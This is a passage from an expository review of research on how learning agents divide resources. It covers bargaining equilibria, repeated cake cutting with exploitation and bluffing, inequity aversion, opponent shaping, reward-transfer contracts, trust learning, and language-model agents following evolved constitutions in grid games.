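A second round of bargaining lets the responder make a counter-offer, but the starting strategies can still decide the outcome. In an example by Kamp and Fish with a discount factor of 0.9, a firm initially offers each of two candidates half the pie. One candidate is initially willing to accept very little and to give the firm everything in the second round. The other initially demands almost everything and offers the firm almost nothing in the second round. If the pie is divided in steps of 5%, the first candidate ends up with 5% and the second with 95%.

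These starting points are extreme, but in simulations with a wider range of them, every pair tested settled on an equilibrium within 300 steps, usually an unequal one. Proposers that started with a low offer did better if they also held out for a high share in the second round.

The proof is limited as a guide to reinforcement learning because its agents see what every alternative would have earned, while a trial-and-error learner sees only the result of what it did. Its agents also make no random errors, which are what eventually break unequal customs in Young's model. Kamp and Fish show that the algorithm performs about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, which gives an agent a good reason to use it. But that guarantee is for a version with a different penalty from the one in the convergence proofs, so the unequal outcomes are not proven for the version an agent has good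 reason to use.

### What tips the outcome towards equality

Swapping roles most clearly evens out the agents' average payoffs. If the two agents in the table took turns as proposer and always offered 0.3, each would average 0.5. In the ultimatum game, assigning roles at random left the agents in the population about equally well off, even when offers were near zero. But swapping roles doesn't reduce the inequality in any single game, and it wouldn't help two candidates who always respond and have learned to accept different minimum offers.

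On a grid, agents may also have unequal roles even when the rules are equal. Bachrach and colleagues moved the strongest agent's starting position from the edge of a patch to ten squares away. When it started close, it could begin negotiating early and demand a large share. Its average share fell sharply as it started further away, because the others had time to form a team without it. An agent that starts next to the richest cells would probably have a similar advantage in a race to claim them.

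Patience makes the split more equal in the game of alternating offers, but it can make the split less equal when agents can leave and look for someone else. Kamp and Fish analysed a market where a firm and a candidate are equally likely to make the first offer, and either can end the talks after a rejection. The threat to leave is credible because one agent's exit ends the talks for both, so if Red expects Blue to leave, Red loses nothing by leaving too.

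These threats can support many splits. A first proposer can always secure at least 1 − d, because the best its partner can get by refusing is the whole pie one round later, which is worth d to it now. This guaranteed minimum shrinks as agents become more patient. The paper describes the parameter for returning to the market as a cost, but in its formulas the parameter is the fraction of future earnings that an agent keeps. When this fraction is 0.2 and two types of candidate are equally common, the most unequal equilibrium gives one type 69% and the other 25% if d is 0.6, and 84% and 6% if d is 0.9. An equal split is also an equilibrium in both cases, so greater patience widens the range of possible splits but doesn't determine which one agents reach.

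In theory, errors move bargainers towards an equal split more consistently, but long memories can delay this almost indefinitely. Learners also usually explore less as training goes on, so an unequal bargain that survives the early, noisy period may last.

Training agents together mainly helps them agree. The delivery agents learned together and reached nearly equal shares, but the automata without fair partners also learned together, and their offers fell to 0.01. An equal split seems to depend more on whether responders learn to reject poor offers before proposers learn that responders will accept them. The delivery agents had a reason to reject poor offers because they might get to propose next. In the ultimatum game, the learners reliably rejected poor offers only when some of their partners refused to accept less and they could drop neighbours that offered too little.

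## Can learning agents divide a resource fairly when each values its parts differently?

Two agents can split ten identical cells equally by taking five each, but land with a river at one end has no obvious equal split, because one agent may want the water and the other the flat ground. Mathematicians study this problem as cake cutting, a model that Hugo Steinhaus introduced in 1948. The cake stands for any resource that agents can divide at any point, such as land or computing time.

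The cake is a line from 0 to 1. Each agent has private values for the parts of the cake, and these add up to 1. In the oldest procedure, cut-and-choose, Red cuts the cake in two and Blue takes the piece it prefers. Even if Red knows nothing about Blue's values, it can secure half the cake's value to itself by cutting the cake into two pieces that it values equally.

There are three common standards of fairness:

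- **Proportionality:** each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the cake by its own measure. For example, Red values its piece at 0.5 and Blue values its own at 0.64.
- **Envy-freeness:** no agent prefers another's piece. One of three agents that values its own piece at 0.4 and a neighbour's at 0.5 has a proportional share but still envies the neighbour.
- **Equitability:** all agents value their own pieces equally. If two agents each value their own piece at 0.4, the division is equitable, though both would gain by swapping.

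With two agents, the first two standards are the same, because an agent that values its piece at half or more of the whole resource's value can't prefer the rest.

Suppose Red values the cake evenly, so a piece is worth its length to Red. Blue is indifferent between the parts to the left and right of 0.7, so each is worth half the cake to Blue, with that value spread evenly within the part. The table shows three cuts, with Blue taking the right-hand piece each time.

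| Cut | Red's value | Blue's value | Equitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | No |
| 0.583 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Just below 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |

All three divisions are proportional and envy-free. The first is the safe choice for Red if it doesn't know Blue's values, but this division favours Blue. The last is the best Red can do if it knows Blue's values.

### Finding the point where Blue is indifferent

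Red can learn Blue's values if the two agents play repeatedly. In *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) analysed a game in which Red cuts an identical cake every round and Blue chooses a piece. In the sequential version, Blue sees the cut before choosing. In the simultaneous version, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had studied earlier, Blue picks left or right before seeing the cut.

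If Blue sees the cut and is short-sighted, it always takes the piece it prefers. Red can then learn from each choice which side of the cut Blue's indifference point is on, and can keep halving the range where that point could be.

| Round | Red's cut | Blue takes | Red gets | Blue's indifference point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Left | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
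| 3 | 0.625 | Right | 0.625 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Right | 0.6875 | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

If Red keeps cutting at 0.6875, then in every later round Red values its own piece at almost 0.7 of the cake and Blue values its own at about 0.51.

Searching further would lose Red points at first, because Blue takes the larger piece whenever Red cuts beyond 0.7. Red's next three cuts would be at about 0.719, 0.703 and 0.695. The first two would lose Red about 0.8 points in total compared with staying at 0.6875. The third would gain it only 0.008 points per round, so Red would need about 100 rounds to recover the loss.

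Brânzei and colleagues measure Red's success by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of what it would have earned by knowing Blue's values from the start. Here that benchmark, called the Stackelberg value, is 0.7 per round. They prove that against a short-sighted Blue, Red can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of log T, so its average shortfall soon becomes tiny. (Their printed algorithm searches for ln T rounds, which is slightly too few for this result, but log₂ T rounds are enough.)

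Blue still gets at least half the cake by its own measure in every round, so the exploitation violates only equitability, not proportionality or envy-freeness.

### How Blue can hide its values

Blue can mislead Red by sometimes taking the piece it likes less. If Red cuts at 0.6875 and Blue takes the left piece, Blue loses only about 0.02 points, while Red loses 0.375.

If Blue always acted as if it were indifferent at 0.6, a Red that searched the same way would settle just below 0.6. Blue would then get 0.57 instead of 0.51, and would have to take its less preferred piece only when Red tested a cut between 0.6 and 0.7.

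A patient Red can limit this kind of bluffing. Suppose Blue will give up at most about T^α points over the whole game by not always taking its preferred piece, where α is less than 1. If Red knows α, it can test five cuts across the remaining range, making each cut many times and going by Blue's majority choice. It then keeps half the range, plus a margin for error, and repeats the process. Red's regret is at most on the order of T^((1+α)/2) × log T, so its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. If Red doesn't know α, the best general guarantee is a regret of about T/log T, so its average shortfall shrinks much more slowly.

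This exploitation depends on Blue seeing the cut. In the simultaneous version, if Blue predictably picks the right-hand piece, Red can cut at 1, leaving that piece empty and taking everything. Blue therefore has to be unpredictable, which stops Red from reliably getting 0.7.

### Holding both averages near a half

Either agent can also keep both agents' average payoffs near a half, whatever the other does. In the simultaneous version, Blue can do this by tossing a fair coin to choose the left or right piece. Each agent then expects half the cake by its own measure, wherever Red cuts.

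When Blue sees the cut first, it can use a deterministic strategy. It divides the cake into about √T intervals that it values equally, and alternates between the left and right pieces separately for cuts within each interval. Two cuts in the same interval are nearly the same, so taking the left piece once and the right piece once gives each agent about one whole cake over the two rounds. If Blue alternated without tracking the intervals separately, Red could cut at 0 or 1 each time and leave Blue with the empty piece.

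With 10,000 rounds, Blue uses 100 intervals worth 0.01 each. Brânzei and colleagues' bounds then guarantee Blue an average of at least 0.49. In the example above, they also limit Red's average to about 0.53.

Red has a harder job because it doesn't know how much Blue values each piece. Its strategy uses Blackwell approachability, a method from 1956 for controlling several averages at once. A player picks a target region and, when the averages are outside it, chooses a move that brings them closer no matter how the opponent responds.

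Red applies this to a long list of imaginary Blues, each with different values. It tracks the average value each of them would have got from the real Blue's choices, and aims to keep every average at or below a half. In each round, it cuts so that the two pieces have the same weighted total value to the imaginary Blues whose averages are above a half, with more weight on those further above.

Suppose two imaginary Blues have equal weight and are equally far above a half. One is indifferent at 0.7, and the other, with mirror-image values, is indifferent at 0.3. If Red cuts at 0.5, whichever piece the real Blue takes is worth 0.64 to one of them and 0.36 to the other. They average exactly a half in that round, which brings their overall average closer to a half.

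The list contains close approximations to every possible Blue, so the real Blue's average can't stay far above a half forever. It also contains a Blue with Red's values. That Blue would get the part of the cake that Red doesn't, so keeping its average at or below a half gives Red an average of at least a half.

The strategy guarantees Red an average of at least 0.46 after 10,000 rounds, which is useful in practice. But the proven limit on Blue's average falls so slowly that, for the Blue in the example, it stays above 1 and rules out nothing until the agents have played more than 10¹⁷ rounds. The strategy may work much faster than the proof shows.

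Half each is equitable, but it isn't Pareto-optimal when the agents' values differ. In the example, cutting at 0.583 and giving Blue the right-hand piece would earn each agent 0.58. Each agent can secure an average of a half without the other's cooperation, so that result is closer to a disagreement point than to a good agreement.

### Two agents that learn from past frequencies

The strategies above are designed to exploit or restrain an opponent. Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is a simpler learning rule. In each round, each agent assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and picks the best reply.

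Brânzei and colleagues study this rule in the simultaneous version. If Blue has taken the right-hand piece more often than the left, Red expects to keep the left-hand piece and cuts at 1, which makes that piece the whole cake. If Red's past cuts have made the left-hand piece worth more to Blue on average, Blue takes left. Red may cut somewhere in the middle only when Blue has taken left and right equally often.

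So in most rounds, one agent gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. Suppose Red has been cutting at 1 and Blue has started taking the left piece. Blue wins every round until it has taken left more often than right. Red then switches to cutting at 0 and wins until the left piece no longer looks better to Blue. These winning streaks tend to get longer as the history grows, because each new round changes the frequencies less.

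Even so, both averages converge to a half. After T rounds, Red's average is within 2√10/√T of a half and Blue's is within √10/√T. These margins are about 0.06 and 0.03 after 10,000 rounds, and halving them takes four times as many rounds.

The outcome is equal only over time, as it is when agents take turns owning everything. An agent that needed some of the resource in every round would do badly during its losing streaks. The agents also gain almost nothing from having different tastes. Their combined payoff is about 1 per round, compared with 1.17 under the equitable cut.

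### Cutting the cake into more pieces

A cutter can gain more from differences in taste if it can make several cuts. Suppose Red values the cake evenly, but Blue places half its value on the middle fifth and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. With one cut, Red can get only about 0.5, because Blue values the two pieces equally when the cut is at the centre. With two cuts, Red can offer Blue slightly more than the middle fifth and keep both ends, which together are worth almost 0.8 to Red.

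Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, extended the sequential game by letting Red make up to k cuts and group the pieces into two bundles, from which Blue chooses one. Regret is still Red's total shortfall from what it could have earned if it had known Blue's values, but that benchmark now depends on the number of cuts. Red can therefore have more regret with two cuts than with one and still earn more.

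With two cuts, Red can fix the left cut and move the right one until Blue is indifferent between the bundles. Red repeats this for many positions of the left cut and keeps the pair of cuts that is best for Red. In the example, Red's share rises from 0.5 with the left cut at 0 to 0.65 at 0.2 and 0.8 at 0.4.

The table shows how fast Red's regret grows with the number of rounds, for a fixed number of cuts. It leaves out logarithmic factors except in the first entry and the last row. The last column assumes that Blue gives up at most about √T points by taking the bundle it likes less, and that Red knows this.

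| What Red can do | Blue always takes its preferred bundle | Blue sometimes bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| One cut | At most log T | T^0.75 |
| Two cuts | T^0.5 | T^0.83 |
| Three or more cuts | T^0.5 | Between T^0.83 and T^0.88 |
| Any division into two bundles | At least T/(log T)² | At least T/(log T)² |

Regret grows faster with two cuts than with one because Blue's values can contain a small irregularity that Red can detect only by cutting inside it. If the irregularity has width w, Red has to search about 1/w places, and it loses a substantial part of the cake with each wrong guess. If Red ignores the irregularity, it loses about w per round, or Tw over T rounds. The two losses are about equal when w is about 1/√T, which gives a regret of about √T.

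Even if Red doesn't know how much Blue is willing to give up, it can keep its regret to about T/log T with any fixed number of cuts. Trying to do much better is risky. In one of Brânzei and Phillips' examples, Blue is indifferent at 5/7 but acts as if it were indifferent at 2/3. If Red tries to finish learning quickly, it doesn't test enough to detect the bluff, and it loses 1/21 of the cake in every round.

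Nobody has proved whether Red's average shortfall against a short-sighted Blue eventually disappears when Red can divide the cake in any way. When Red makes three or more cuts against a bluffing Blue, the upper and lower bounds don't match. The lower bounds against a short-sighted Blue apply only to cutters that don't randomise. The 2026 theorems all concern exploitation, so they don't show whether either agent can keep both averages near a half when Red makes several cuts.

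### From cakes to painted cells

We can infer little from these results about whether agents will stop overwriting each other, because the rules of cake cutting make overwriting impossible. Red can't take back a piece once Blue has chosen it, whereas an agent on a painted grid can repaint a division it dislikes.

Each round also starts with a new cake, so a bad cut does no lasting damage. In Territory, if an agent destroys a wall while testing its neighbour's reaction, the wall stays destroyed for the rest of the episode. The closest match to repeated cake-cutting is a pair of agents that meet on the same map over many episodes, because the map resets after each one.

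Most of the games in which agents overwrite each other also have more than two players. Nine agents share the Rooms map, for example, and cut-and-choose alone can't divide it among them. With more than two agents, a proportional division can still leave one agent envying another.

The agents in these proofs also know their own values exactly, whereas a reinforcement learner must learn them from its rewards. Fictitious play is the only case in which both agents follow a general learning rule. Brânzei and colleagues leave open what happens with randomised learning algorithms, such as those that gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well.

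Red could still exploit Blue in the same way. Suppose Blue repaints a cell only when the cell is worth more to Blue than the time needed to win it back. Red could take one cell at a time and learn from Blue's reactions which cells Blue will defend. Red could then keep all the others, and the fighting would stop at a border that suited Red much better than Blue. Blue could move that border by defending some cells that weren't worth the effort, so some of the overwriting between learning agents could be bluffing. Neither paper tests this on a grid.

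## Which changes to training or rules make the split fairer?

Agents that share a grid can repaint it when they dislike how it is divided, so a fair split lasts only if they have a reason to keep to it. Designers can give them a reason by changing their rewards, how they learn, or which agreements they can make. Most experiments with these changes measured the agents' total reward, and few measured whether their shares became more equal.

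### Disliking unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtracted points from an agent's reward whenever its earnings differed from the others'. They adapted a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent with payoff rᵢ among N agents has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

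The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which resembles envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which resembles guilt.

Suppose Red holds eight cells on the strip and Blue holds two. If Red gives Blue one cell, Red loses 1 point and the gap shrinks by 2, so Red prefers to do this only if β is above 1/2. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05, but that β looks far too low to make Red share.

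The version for Markov games has a stronger effect than the value of β suggests, though. Agents rarely earn rewards on the same step, so this version compares running totals in which older rewards fade. If the totals keep 95% of their value from one step to the next, a steady gap of 1 point per step builds up to 20 points. A β of 0.05 then subtracts 1 point per step from the richer agent's reward, enough to make Red prefer an equal split.

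Guilt and envy helped in different games, each with five agents. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a river for apples to grow, agents with guilt earned a high total reward, and two of the five cleaned consistently. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent that isn't cleaning doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, an orchard where overpicking stops apples from growing back, envy helped much more. A single envious agent among the five kept the harvest sustainable by fining the others when they picked too much. However, each fine took 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that imposed it. An apple was worth only 1 point, so the group lost much of its gains to fines.

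The benefits of guilt and envy disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for inequality. Both seem to work by giving agents a signal soon after one of them takes too much, long before the resource runs out.

The gain in total reward is clearer than any gain in equality. Hughes and colleagues plot equality in Clean Up during training but draw no conclusion from it. If the same two agents did all the cleaning and ate nothing while the other three shared the apples equally, the equality index would be only 0.6.

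Two smaller tests show how guilt and envy each affect a division. In one, an agent could send its remaining apples to its partner, and guilty agents sometimes did, although this could only reduce their own harvest. In the other, an agent with fewer apples could destroy its partner's remaining ones. Envious agents did so although they gained no apples, so envy can narrow a gap just by making one agent poorer.

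Inequity aversion works only if agents can see each other's rewards and those rewards are comparable. Agents that dislike getting more than others are also easy to exploit, so most of the group has to share that dislike. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) cites the 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues as evidence that inequity aversion robustly helps cooperation. Hughes and colleagues made a weaker claim, that its success depends on the task.

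### Rewarding agents for a fair outcome

A designer can give all the agents the same reward, calculated from everyone's payoffs with a welfare function. The choice of function matters more than the decision to share the reward. If the function adds up everyone's payoffs, no agent gains by fighting over the strip, but every division of the ten dry cells gives the same reward.

The Nash product favours an equal split if fighting would earn both agents nothing. An extra point for either agent then raises the logarithm of the product by about 1 divided by what that agent already has. With eight cells for Red and two for Blue, a small gain for Blue counts four times as much as the same gain for Red, so training pushes towards five each.

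The functions give different splits when the agents value cells differently. In the earlier example where Red values only the five left-hand cells, maximising either the sum or the Nash product gives Red 20 points and Blue 5, while maximising the smaller payoff gives each agent 8.

Shared rewards also make learning harder. An agent gets credit for what the others do, so it may learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues note that this confusion over credit grows with the number of agents, and that designers may not have access to everyone's rewards.

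Training on a shared reward doesn't prepare agents for selfish partners. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024), agents trained to maximize the sum of their rewards in a negotiation game earned a lot with each other. But they had never learned to retaliate, so ordinary selfish agents exploited them.

The 2021 tit-for-tat agents of Stastny and colleagues avoided this by combining a policy trained on a welfare function with a punishing policy, though their scores don't show how equal the agents' rewards were.

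### Shaping what the other agent learns

Agents can also remain selfish but take account of each other's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that Stastny and colleagues later tested. A LOLA agent improves its policy against the one the other agent will have after its next learning step, rather than against the other agent's current policy, as an independent learner does.

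Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in Red's and Blue's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. Red then tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

Here Δθ₂ is the step Blue will take to increase its own reward, and ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in Blue's policy affect Red. The last term is large when Blue's step also benefits Red. Red can influence that step because what Blue learns depends on how Red responds to Blue.

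In the repainting game, Blue gains by holding back only if this raises Red's chance of holding back in return by more than 60 percentage points. If Red changes its policy so that this increase goes from 50 to 70 points, Blue stops learning to attack and starts learning to hold back. A LOLA agent playing Red would take this effect on Blue's learning into account, but an independent learner wouldn't.

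Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Independent learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in a grid game, even when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its actions.

Two LOLA agents in a symmetric game can raise their total reward and share it equally. But one LOLA agent facing an independent learner earns more than its opponent, so using LOLA on only one side can make the split less equal. Separately trained LOLA agents may also settle on different agreements, as the cross-play tests in bargaining games showed.

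LOLA assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is false when the other agent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push agents away from a stable solution they have reached.

### Returning favours

Duque and colleagues' 2024 method, Advantage Alignment, does the same job without simulating the other agent's next learning step. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is for an agent than its average result from the same situation. Red judges its actions by the adjusted value

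A* = A₁ + w × P × A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for Red and Blue, P is the discounted sum of Red's past advantages, and w is a positive weight. If things have gone well for Red, it favours actions that help Blue. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt Blue.

Suppose a repaint has an advantage of 0.6 for Red and −1 for Blue, and w is 0.5. If P is 2, the adjusted value is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and Red learns to hold back. If P is −2, the adjusted value is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and Red learns to attack.

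The negotiation experiment used a simplified version of the game by Cao and colleagues. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Both agents simultaneously submit a demand between 0 and 5 for each item. An agent's reward is its demand times the item's value to it, divided by the larger of 5 and the sum of the two demands. The table shows an agent's average reward per item if each agent prefers half the items.

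| | The other demands 5 of what it prefers and 1 of the rest | The other demands 5 of everything |
|---|---|---|
| The agent demands 5 of what it prefers and 1 of the rest | 2.17 | 1.33 |
| The agent demands 5 of everything | 2.33 | 1.50 |

In one study, two agents divided items in a game that is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to demand everything. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to leave each other the preferred items, and an opponent that always demanded everything couldn't exploit them. Their combined reward rose, but the study doesn't report how equally they shared it. Cooperation gives fairly equal shares in this setup because both agents are equally likely to prefer an item.

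Duque and colleagues also tested the method on Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot game in which seven agents share six patches of apples. Five copies of their agent played alongside two bots that overharvest. On a scale where an agent moving at random scores 0, the copies scored an average of 1.63 across two scenarios, and the next best method scored 0.94. The researchers used the best of ten trained agents, so a typical one may do worse.

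Like the contest ranking in Territory, the score doesn't measure how the five copies shared the apples with each other or with the bots, because it counts only the copies' average reward. The apple game also has no cells to repaint, so its results are indirect evidence about overwriting.

Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of what each action is worth to the other agent. The researchers therefore made the item values public in the negotiation game, so that their agents would not have an unfair advantage over the PPO agents. They also prove that the method leaves any Nash equilibrium unchanged, which means an unequal equilibrium is as stable as a cooperative one. If Red has settled on eight cells and Blue on two, and neither gains by changing its policy alone, the method gives them no reason to change.

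We don't yet know whether such agents would form teams on a grid. *Research update* (Rachum, 2025) describes work in progress with six agents that eat olives on an 8 by 8 grid and can attack their neighbours. An attack reduces the target's reward to zero for that step. Rachum hopes that pairs will learn to stop attacking each other and then defend their territory together.

By June 2025 he had reached roughly the fourth of nine planned stages. Only one agent could attack, it couldn't move, and he had raised its reward for attacking. The others learned to stay away from it, and uneaten olives piled up around it. Even if teams do form, their members might be peaceful only toward one another.

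### Agreements that agents can't break

A contract can make overwriting unprofitable without changing how the agents learn. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree in advance to transfer rewards to each other under specified conditions. Agents choose whether to accept a contract, and once they do, the transfers are automatic.

Suppose Red and Blue agree that whenever one repaints the other's cell, it gives the other 0.7 points. The table uses the version of the repainting game where a clash swaps the cells.

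| What the agents do | No contract (Red, Blue) | Contract (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither repaints | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only Red repaints | 1.6, 0 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Only Blue repaints | 0, 1.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Both repaint | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by not repainting, regardless of what the other does, so neither repaints and neither has to pay. Any payment above 0.6 points has this effect, because an attacker gains 0.6 points. Retaliation could keep the peace only with a discount factor of at least 0.6, but the contract works even for agents that care only about the current step.

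Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can see the whole state of a Markov game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, they maximise the group's total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The researchers also developed a method for training agents in the game with contracts, and those agents reached high total rewards in several social dilemmas.

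The theorem doesn't cover how equally agents share that total. If Red makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in an ultimatum game, it can add a fee to the contract. Without an agreement, each agent earns 0.6 points per step, so Blue gains by accepting any fee below 0.4. Red could end up with almost 1.4 points and Blue with little more than 0.6, which would lower the equality index from 1 to 0.8.

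Side payments can also make a split more equal without reducing the total. The table shows three earlier examples in which the highest total required an unequal split.

| Example | Highest total without payments | Best equal outcome without payments | Highest total with an equalising payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours (Red, Blue) | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Strip with different values (Red, Blue) | 20, 5 | 8, 8 | 12.5, 12.5 |
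| One episode of the berry field (agent that prefers red, agent that prefers green) | 151, 76 | 76, 76 | 113.5, 113.5 |

In each case, the agents choose the arrangement that earns the most points in total, and the one that gains more compensates the other with some of its points. They no longer have to choose between efficiency and equality, provided a point is worth the same to both. The agent giving up points still has to agree to the transfer.

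Agents could instead sign contracts about actions, such as a promise never to enter the other's half. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that these are harder to specify and enforce than agreements about payments, because they may have to cover every combination of actions in every state. The strip has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colour patterns, before counting the agents' positions. A payment agreement can cover all of these states with one rule.

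The same paper discusses an alternative in which agents give up harmful actions or agree to use them less often. This disarmament improves results in some games but can't resolve every social dilemma.

A payment rule still needs a trusted record of who owned each cell and a way to transfer points. Independently developed agents would also need to pay each other in a currency both value, since one developer can't simply add points to the reward of another developer's agent.

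### Trust without contracts

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, developed a method that needs neither enforcement nor information about the others' rewards. In Emergent Trust Learning, each agent keeps a trust value T between −1 and 1 and changes it after each step by

ΔT = a × s − b × d + c × (T̄ − T)

The signal s is high when conditions are good for the agent, such as when plenty of food remains nearby. The signal d is high after harm or unfair treatment. T̄ is a long-term average of trust, and a, b and c are weights. The agent keeps doing what has worked when trust is high and stable, and explores more when trust is unstable.

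In the grid experiment, agents harvested tiles that then gave little or nothing for a while. Across 30 runs, agents with trust clashed over tiles less often per step than the same learners without it, and left more of the resource at the end of each episode. Chen and colleagues show both differences only in graphs and don't state their size. The clashes were over tiles to harvest, not tiles that another agent had painted, so fewer clashes don't necessarily mean less overwriting.

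One paper reports that trust made returns more even without lowering individual scores, but it gives no equality measure to show that returns became more even. Avoiding crowded tiles could leave a cautious agent with poorer ones.

Their Tower experiment is closer to a test of fair division. A platform carries four units of food down past four agents, one on each floor, and each agent can take up to two units. Everyone survives if each takes one, but if the top two agents take two each, the others get nothing. The agents swap floors at random after each round.

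The trusting agents' success rate stayed above 90%, while two standard learning methods never became reliable. After the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for 200 episodes, the trusting agents took about 3,000 episodes to get back above 90%.

Some of this success may come from the design of the signals. In the main test, the success rate started high and stayed flat, so the agents seem to have had little left to learn. The method requires no communication, but designers have to decide what counts as support or harm in each game.

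### Language models that follow written rules

The agents so far learned by playing the games. In two 2026 studies, the agents were copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B that received the game's rules in a prompt, and playing didn't change the model. The researchers changed only the prompt's list of behavioural rules, or constitution.

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents in two teams on a 6 by 6 grid. The agents gathered materials for building projects and could attack or steal from each other. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could survive by holding back its rivals.

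The researchers also had GPT-OSS-120B revise the constitution repeatedly, and they kept the best-scoring versions. The winning constitution told agents to deposit materials immediately and to attack only if attacked. It raised project progress to 91%, compared with 30% for a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. There were no attacks or thefts under either constitution. The gain came from agents wasting fewer turns on messages, which fell from 62.2% of actions to 0.9%.

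Niranjani and colleagues used a longer version of the game to compare evolved rules with rules the agents made themselves. Every ten turns, the agents could propose amendments and vote on them without debate. The table shows averages over ten runs for each condition.

| Constitution | Attacks and thefts per run | Project progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 62% |
| Rules the agents voted for | 1.6 | 70% |
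| Evolved rules | 0 | 92% |

The evolved rules ended the fighting and raised output. The agents' own rules seemed to help a little, but the difference in overall score from having no constitution wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also favours the evolved rules, because the search optimised them for the same score the study used to judge them.

Evolved rules can do harm when the game changes. In a public goods game, agents put tokens into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, the search produced rules telling agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't. When the researchers cut the multiplier to 0.75, each contribution reduced the group's total, but the agents kept contributing. The evolved rules then scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the agents' own rules and 0.513 for no rules.

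Neither study measured equality between agents, although the agents often made rules about it. They adopted some form of redistribution in seven of the ten main public goods runs. One group voted to give 5% of the communal wealth to the poorest quarter of players whenever inequality was high. The rule was worded as if the payment would happen automatically, but nothing in the simulation carried it out.
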